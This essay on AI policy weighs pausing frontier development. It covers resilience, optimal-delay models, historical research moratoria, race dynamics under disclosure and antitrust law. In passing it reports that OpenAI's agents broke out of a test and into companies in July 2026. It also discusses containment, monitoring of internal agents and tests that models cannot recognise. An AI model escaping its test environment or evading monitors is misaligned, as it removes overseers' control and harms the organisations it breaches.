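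Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptical view that superintelligence wouldn't quickly cure nearly every disease, because drug trials take years and discovering drugs isn't the slow part. But they ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps by doing more of the testing in computer simulations. If they are right, delaying new models would do less harm than the estimate of 20 million lives suggests, and leaving medical institutions unreformed would do more. A short lead over China would also matter less than how well each country uses AI.

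Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word didn't mean unimportant. They objected to treating AI as a separate species that might act on its own. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

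Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to be central to AI policy and call it the most neglected defence. Resilience means that society can withstand harm and recover, whoever caused it. For example, hospitals keep working when their computers fail, utilities can run equipment by hand, and software makers fix flaws quickly. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a good argument for this approach, because fixing the flaws that Fable 5 found would also have protected people from attackers using other models. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes such defences more valuable.

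Governments have started working on adaptation. Britain's AI Security Institute has a Societal Resilience Team that monitors how people use frontier AI, assesses the risks for ministers and develops policy proposals, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But assessing a weakness is much easier than repairing it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Their warning supports the call for resilience but also suggests that adaptation is already falling behind.

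Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that people find the harmful uses of each new technology before the good ones, because destroying things is easier than building them. Laws and customs eventually caught up in the past, but they say society can no longer do this reliably. If they are right, resilience requires pacing AI development so that defenders can finish preparing for one generation of models before the next arrives.

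The bottlenecks also slow some uses of AI more than others. A hospital has to buy a model, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers before any patient benefits, but a cyberattack can harm a company that has never adopted AI. Slow institutions didn't protect the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. This is probably the best reply to Kapoor and colleagues, because the harms that most worry advocates of pacing need the least cooperation from society.

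Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers frontier agents produced. Their view would be much weaker if agents began to pass such tests, or if AI caused serious harm faster than well-prepared institutions could respond. Agents that can't run research alone may also speed it up a great deal, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests.

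In practice, this view overlaps considerably with the case for pacing. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", and object only when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Like Amodei and Landemore, they want serious reform of institutions. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026), which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan co-wrote, also argues for independent evaluation. Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems could provide it. Resilience depends on transparency and incident reports as much as pacing does, because people can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. Australian officials, for example, couldn't fix their Medicare portal while OpenAI kept the breach to itself.

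The remaining disagreement is over what to do while institutions catch up. Advocates of pacing would hold back the next model, while Kapoor and colleagues would put most of the effort into preparing for it. A policy can do some of both. A short delay in release also makes society more resilient if defenders get the model early, as some did with Claude Mythos 5, and use the time to fix the flaws it finds.

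## Does slowing down make a technology safer?

Slowing down lowers the risk only if protective work advances more in the extra time than dangerous capabilities do. Delaying a release does no good if nobody uses the time, and it can do harm if rivals spend it building something more dangerous. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, warns that a badly designed pause can make this balance worse, because the people who worry most about the risks may stop working while those who worry less continue at speed.

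Delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it otherwise.

### How long a delay is worth it

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that launching a very capable AI system today carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and that each year of safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that each year without the system does society as much harm, through lost cures and income, as one extra percentage point of risk.

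| Year of delay | Risk at the end of the year | Fall in risk that year | Total gain so far, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 2.0 points | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 1.6 points | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1.3 points | 1.88 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.02 points | 1.90 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.8 points | 1.72 |

The benefit of delay barely exceeds the loss in the fourth year and falls short of it in the fifth, so the best delay is four years. Each year's benefit is the remaining risk multiplied by the share of it that safety work removes that year. In this example, the benefit equals the yearly loss when the remaining risk is 5 per cent. If the system had started below that level, any delay would have been a mistake.

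The result depends heavily on how productive the safety work is. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk each year, even a one-year delay would not be worthwhile. If it removed half, the best delay would be three years, because researchers would remove most of the risk sooner. The number of deaths caused by delay matters just as much. If each year of delay caused 20 million deaths, equivalent to a quarter of a percentage point of risk, the best delay would be ten years.

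A delay that would otherwise be worthwhile can do more harm than good if less careful rivals keep working. If they added 1.5 points of risk during the first year, the delay would reduce risk by only half a point instead of two, which would not be enough to outweigh its harms.

### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* does this calculation in years of life, counting only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. If the only options were to launch now or never, they would gain from a launch as long as the chance of extinction was below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth about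 40 years.

He then allows for waiting. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (0.025), *m₁* the rate afterwards (about 0.0007), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should go ahead at a risk of 18.6 per cent, or nearly one in five. These are some of the waiting times Bostrom's paper gives:

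| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor almost useless. Bostrom shows that caring less about the distant future makes some of these waits much longer. If a 50 per cent risk falls by 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year raises the best wait from zero to 29 years.

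The 1,400-year figure matters even more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, then under the same formula a society that faces a 20 per cent risk and cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year should wait almost 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be 6.4 per cent. Someone who doubts that AI will abolish ageing can therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still favour a long delay.

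In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes much faster once researchers can study the finished system. They might remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, and a lower rate after that. If the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is as long as the two fast stages last. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in many of his scenarios developers should speed up until they have the system. Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 relies on a similar idea.

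But Bostrom's pause comes after the system is built and before it is deployed, and his calculation assumes the danger comes at deployment. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, before any release. If a system is dangerous as soon as it exists, the months spent studying it are risky too, and the case for hurrying to reach the pause is much weaker.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them. Bostrom says he has set their interests aside for later work. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. Binder's earlier *A simple model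 of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. The people who decide when to launch may therefore be willing to launch too early, even if they expect to share the consequences.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, move the work to less scrupulous developers or the armed forces, or never end. He doesn't recommend any particular policy.

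### Seven months without gene splicing

By 1973 biologists could splice genes from different organisms together and grow them in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some of them worried that a modified strain might escape and spread disease. But at a meeting on laboratory hazards that January, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would slow cancer research and said "it behooves us to accept some risk", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

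In July 1974, 11 scientists, including several pioneers of recombinant DNA, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. In the meantime, the scientists said, the government should set up a committee to measure the hazards, find ways to stop the molecules spreading and write guidelines, and researchers should hold an international meeting early the next year.

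Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where others drew up the AI principles in 2017. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* kept some experiments on hold, including those with toxin genes or the most dangerous microbes.

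The participants also realised they could engineer bacteria that would barely survive outside a laboratory, and expected this to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines required some experiments to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

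The feared diseases never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were probably right. If so, the moratorium didn't prevent a disaster. It was still a precaution that required little sacrifice, and Berg credits it with winning the public's trust and helping to avoid restrictive national laws. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that the local rules that followed around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there.

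*Scientific slop*, a critique of how researchers govern their use of AI, gives a less favorable account, because scientists dropped most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew. The National Library of Medicine attributes the change to experience showing that the dangers were minimal. Both explanations could be true. The case doesn't show whether scientists would have kept the rules if the experiments had proved dangerous and their competitors had carried on anyway.

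### Three years without certain virus grants

In October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding some "gain-of-function" research, which gives viruses new abilities. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Scientists were already arguing about two 2011 studies that made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. According to Discover magazine, 21 studies lost their funding.

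Officials used the pause to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research and write a new policy. They lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, and replaced it with a special review for the riskiest proposals (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*). Some experts said at the time that the policy left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

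ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the health department's preparedness office, lists only four projects that reviewers considered while the policy was active. Perhaps few scientists wanted to do such work, or the definition was so narrow that most of it escaped review. The pause also applied only to American federal money, so laboratories with other funding could continue. It produced a procedure but no technical safeguard like the weakened bacteria that made gene splicing itself safer. The question was still unsettled in May 2025, when President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a new policy.

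### The six months that nobody took

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

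No leading developer stopped. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a six-month pause might hardly have affected OpenAI, which was in the lead. Its competitors could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. It was also unclear where they would have had to stop, because OpenAI had not revealed how much compute GPT-4 had used.

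### What made 1974 work, and whether AI has it

The scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium had few people to persuade, and most American researchers in the field depended on one funder. It was clear which experiments were off limits. The organisers had also set tasks for the pause and a date for the meeting that would decide what happened next. The 2014 pause also involved a single funder and a fairly clear list of viruses, but its task was mainly to produce a policy, which took three years.

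AI in 2026 has fewer important actors than gene splicing had. Five American companies and a handful of Chinese ones do most of the frontier training. But they get their money from investors and customers, not from a research agency that could cut them all off, and any company that stopped alone would lose a lot. Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would work as well for disputes where people had large economic interests. The nearest equivalent to the NIH's control over grants is probably control over the supply of advanced chips.

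A ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute would set a clear enough stopping point. It would be much harder to say when a company had stopped using AI to improve AI, since its staff and agents do that as part of their ordinary work.

The hardest feature of earlier pauses to copy in AI may be a clear task to complete. Developers could use a pause to build test environments that their agents can't escape and to make sure that monitors cover every agent they use internally. An embedded evaluator could confirm when both jobs were done, so everyone would know when to end the pause. Designing tests that a model can't recognise as tests would be more valuable, but nobody knows how to do it or how long it would take. A pause that lasts until researchers have solved the whole problem of controlling AI would have no obvious end date, which makes it harder to agree on and to end.

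### Chips and ideas saved up for later

Opponents of a pause also worry about "overhang", which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. If a government bans large training runs but chips and methods keep improving, developers can make suddenly more capable systems when the ban ends. Safety researchers would then have little time to study the intermediate models, and society would have little time to adapt to them.

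Suppose that better methods keep cutting the compute needed for the same performance to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and that a developer's stock of chips doubles every year. After a one-year ban on large training runs, the developer's next run could be effectively six times as large as its last, and after a two-year ban, 36 times as large. After a 14-day wait, it could be only about 7 per cent larger.

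Even if developers fully caught up after a pause, they would only be where they would have been without it. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that overhang makes a pause less useful from the claim that it makes a pause harmful. The second claim also requires a reason to think that a late jump is more dangerous than reaching the same level earlier in smaller steps. The jump could be more dangerous if most safety lessons come from working with each new generation of models, but it need not be if developers have spent the pause building protections that also work on later models.

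It is also unclear whether technologies usually catch up to their old trend after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress that found no good example of an overhang. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 someone broke the record with a jet-powered car, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite get back to the old trend. In a later discussion of the study, figures for total naval tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the American navy between the world wars, but not for most other great powers.

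AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people move elsewhere, and suppliers improve important parts more slowly after losing a major customer. These reasons are less reassuring about Bostrom's fear that a pause would never end. The historical record also isn't strong evidence about AI, because governments have rarely banned a technology and later lifted the ban entirely. The point about suppliers may not apply to AI at all, since companies would still buy chips to run their existing models for customers.

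*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that stored-up compute matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI does research without people. That is a good reason to worry less about chips, but it makes the choice of what to pause more important. If a government stopped only large training runs, researchers could keep using their current models to find better methods, and the stock of unused ideas might grow faster than it does now. Leicht expects politicians to pass an incomplete pause like this, which would bind only one country and wouldn't limit internal use of models.

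A government could reduce the jump by ending a pause in stages, for example by allowing each new training run to be at most twice as large as the last. That would limit how quickly developers could put stockpiled chips to use, but it would do less about ideas accumulated during the pause, because a developer with much better methods could make a large advance without using more compute.

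## Does sharing information calm a race or intensify it?

A pause is easier to keep if each developer can see that its rivals are keeping it too. But news about a rival can start a race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Developers can also hurry because they know too little and overestimate their rivals' progress. Whether openness helps therefore depends on what developers learn and what they would otherwise have assumed.

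### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later researchers have built on. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds a very powerful AI first. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner.

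A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is "enmity". If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if *e* is 1, it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster. OpenAI promised in its Charter to help a careful rival that was about to win, which was in effect a promise to keep *e* low.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the laggard can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the difference by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *D* to it. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader if

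*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | None |

A bitter race is very dangerous despite the leader's advantage, because any extra caution would let the laggard overtake. A wider lead reduces the risk as much as a friendlier rival does. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would cut the risk at the highest level of enmity from 80 to 60 per cent.

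### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so a high *µ* means that ability matters much more than recklessness. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | *µ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
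|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

Teams are safest when they don't know their own capability. Cutting corners always makes a team's own success less safe, but it changes who wins only if the two teams' capabilities are very close. Once teams know their own capability, weak ones take risks because they expect to lose otherwise. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as *µ* rises. If both capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners whenever their capabilities are close, which happens more often than both being weak. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information".

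The last two rows of the table are an exception, which the paper also notes. When enmity is lower and ability matters little, public information is safer than private information, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can be careful without much risk of losing.

The risk also depends on the number of teams. With public capabilities, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, it is 42 per cent for two teams and 67 per cent for five, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own.

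In 2013 nobody knew how hard it would be to build a powerful AI, so researchers had little idea of their own chances. Frontier developers can't return to that ignorance, because they now publish test scores with almost every release. They can still choose how much to reveal about unreleased models, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

### How much a small lead is worth

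The team with the highest score always wins in this model, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption with one that leaves room for luck. In their model, a team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A margin of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 77 per cent chance if *m* is 6, and a 98 per cent chance if *m* is 20.

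The surprising result depends on this assumption. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer. As *m* falls, luck matters more and cutting corners gains a team less, so two teams that can see they are close both become much more careful. Weak teams that can't see their rivals change their behaviour more slowly. If they could see how far behind they were, some would give up the race.

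Small leads haven't decided the AI race so far. The leading American companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and Chinese developers have stayed in business while several months behind. So for now, publishing information about capabilities probably calms the race more than it intensifies it. Recursive self-improvement could change that if the first developer to achieve it gained a permanent lead.

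The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive in this way. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in 1939 and 1940 estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it spent much more on speed and relatively less on safety. If AI follows the same course, publishing capabilities will become more dangerous just when the public most needs to know about them.

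The effect of a wide lead depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. An earlier version, summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, found that a wider gap lowers the risk between friendlier rivals but raises it between bitter ones. Evidence of a big American lead might therefore reassure a rival American company but alarm the Chinese government.

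In these models, it is also true that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause one too, both sides took fewer precautions, because caution slowed each side as much as before but protected it less. AI seems to fit this version better, since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July even though OpenAI had not won the race.

### The missile gap and other secret races

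In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Americans couldn't check this, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961, when it had 40 such missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly revealed its real strength.

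Secrecy helps explain why the race started, but not why it went on for so long. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that the missile gap was imaginary.

The atomic bomb is a similar case. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". Yet the Americans kept working on the bomb, and taking risks, after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Accurate information about a rival is much more useful before a project has staff, factories and political supporters.

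In other cases, publicity started a race or secrecy prevented one. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was working on a satellite but underestimated its progress. President Eisenhower made speed a priority only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. No rival raced to match it, because none knew how far it had got.

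Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they aren't an independent test of it. The cases suggest that learning the truth calms a race when a rival is weaker than feared and intensifies it when the rival is stronger. Legislators have to write a disclosure rule before they know which of these it will reveal.

### Capability, safety methods and compliance

Besides information about their capabilities, developers can share methods for making AI safe and evidence that they are keeping their commitments. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, argued that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good. Openness about source code, science and possibly capability worried him more, because it could make the race so close that no developer could use a safety method that slowed its own work.

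Sharing a safety method can lower the risk in the two-team model. Suppose a new method halves the speed a team loses by taking precautions, and both teams adopt it. A team's score becomes *c* − *s*/2, so the laggard has to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader can choose a safety level of *s* = 2*D*/*e*. With a lead (*D*) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, the risk falls from 80 to 60 per cent, as it would if the lead doubled. It is best for every contender to have the method, since nobody knows in advance who will win.

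A safety method can also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell. Developers could reasonably hold back a method like this while sharing one that only catches misbehaviour.

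Evidence about compliance affects the race by changing the reward for cutting corners. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing in that round. If ignoring safety doubles a team's speed, an undetected team gets two-thirds of the market against a safe rival instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the final prize, the team gains by cutting corners only if the chance of being found out is below a quarter.

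News about a rival's conduct can also spread bad behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment whose main analysis covered 338 people playing in pairs. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and they tended to take more risks when behind. These patterns emerged in exploratory analyses after the planned predictions had failed, so the evidence is fairly weak. But it suggests that a public report of a violation should come with a penalty, because rivals may otherwise take the report as permission to do the same.

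### How fast the news has to travel

Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long developers can go without checking on each other. In their model, two firms agree to advance no faster than safety work does, but each sees its rival's internal progress only after a delay. A firm that cheats can build a lead during that delay.

Take some invented values. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 30 per cent. Safety work advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. The longest delay the agreement can survive then depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety:

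| Yearly rate of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | Longest delay the agreement can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, because the firms race anyway |
| 6% | About 8 months |
| 10% | About 3 years and 4 months |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

A firm that cheated on the agreement for eight months before its rival noticed would gain the equivalent of four months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Evaluators are most useful at intermediate levels of risk, because they couldn't make the agreement hold at the lowest levels and wouldn't be needed at the highest. Even at intermediate levels, they can only make restraint possible, since both firms will race if each expects the other to, however good their information is.

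Faster news of a rival's stopping doesn't always make firms more likely to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop for good and suspect that the other may be the kind that never stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. If the model's time unit is a year, the two can still stop on the same date when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If the average is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it is less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rival that is willing to stop will soon follow.

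In the example, this setback disappears if each firm thinks the chance is above about 12 per cent. Developers that had spent years inspecting one another's work would probably trust each other at least that much. A weak reporting system could be worse than none where trust is very low.

### Warnings that rivals also read

A safety warning can reveal capability even if it contains no technical details. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model with this capability. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that the public record doesn't show whether it changed OpenAI's plans.

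In Ding's model, a laboratory that has found a danger can warn the public, which helps defenders but may make a rival speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the biggest leads to lose, so they stay silent more often. In one numerical example, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories that find a danger report it, compared with 28 per cent of others. In the same example, 61 per cent of warnings make the rival speed up.

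If laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, about 31 per cent of advanced laboratories report the danger, publicly or privately, and only 8 per cent of public warnings make the rival speed up. The total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as without the confidential channel, even though that channel reaches fewer defenders than a public warning does. The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that no confidential warning leaks.

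In Ding's model, if legislators reward public warnings too highly, rivals speed up in response so often that the total risk of an accident rises. Compulsory public reports wouldn't solve this. In the same example, a rival would always speed up after a compulsory report, because it would know that advanced laboratories weren't holding back. A law that requires laboratories to report dangers should therefore send the reports to officials and defenders before the public.

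### Copying, misuse and theft

Publishing research lets rivals copy it. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. In the two-team model, copying narrows the lead. Cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the risk from 80 to 90 per cent when enmity is 1, but from zero to 50 per cent when enmity is 0.2. Copying therefore does the most harm between fairly friendly rivals, because it shrinks the lead that let the leader be careful.

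Publishing a model's weights also makes misuse harder to prevent, since users can remove the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with openness based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Weaker models could then stay fully open, so researchers and small companies would keep many of the benefits.

Rivals can also steal information that nobody has published. Spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Stolen model weights could help a rival much faster, because the thief would have a working model as soon as it had enough chips to run it. The American lead in AI of about seven months could disappear almost immediately.

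Each extra organisation that holds a secret gives thieves another target. If ten organisations each had a 2 per cent chance of losing a copy in a year, the chance that at least one would lose it would be about 18 per cent. Bringing evaluators to the model, as Anthropic does with METR's team, is therefore safer than sending them copies.

### Which disclosures to require

A designer should want rivals to know a lot about one another's conduct and much less about how to build a more capable model:

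| Information | Who should get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer ran its tests and kept to agreed limits | Everyone, including rivals | Every quarter, and at once after a serious violation |
| Methods that make precautions cheaper | Everyone, unless they also raise capability or help attackers | As soon as they work |
| A newly discovered danger | Officials and people who can fix it, then the public | At once, with publication after the fix |
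| Detailed capabilities of unreleased models | Evaluators and the government | Throughout development |
| Weights and training methods of the most capable models | Only evaluators working on the developer's premises | When an assessment needs them |

The public should still learn when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, even if that encourages a rival. A notice that the model has crossed a published threshold helps rivals much less than the model's full test results or an account of how the developer trained it.

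The most valuable information to share is whether a company is staying within an agreed limit, but evidence of compliance, like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment, can also reveal the company's capabilities. A rival deciding whether to hold back only needs to know whether Anthropic complied, and an evaluator that both companies trust could answer yes or no without sharing that material.

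Even that answer can reveal something. If an evaluator announced that Anthropic had begun its 14-day wait before using a new model, competitors would learn that Anthropic had a new model. A quarterly report covering every wait since the previous report would hide when each one began. The information would be up to three months old, but an agreement between developers could still hold despite that delay in all but the least dangerous of the cases worked out above.

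## Can rival developers cooperate without forming a cartel?

Developers that agree to hold back may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". An agreement to improve products more slowly is suspect for the same reason as an agreement to make fewer of them. Customers get less than they would under competition, and they can't switch to a better supplier because the others are holding back too.

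American courts condemn some agreements outright, mainly those in which competitors fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Prosecutors only have to prove that the agreement existed, and good intentions are no excuse. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Courts weigh most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement seriously harmed competition. The defendants can reply that it also helped competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could have built alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

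An agreement to slow AI looks like a limit on output, but judges are reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without weighing its effects. Developers might therefore get the chance to defend theirs, though the danger of AI could still be a poor defence.

### Safety as an excuse

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics barred them from discussing fees until a customer had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do inferior work, making buildings and bridges dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was good for the public, so an industry that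 wanted an exception had to persuade Congress, not a judge. The Court didn't need to decide whether price competition made bridges less safe.

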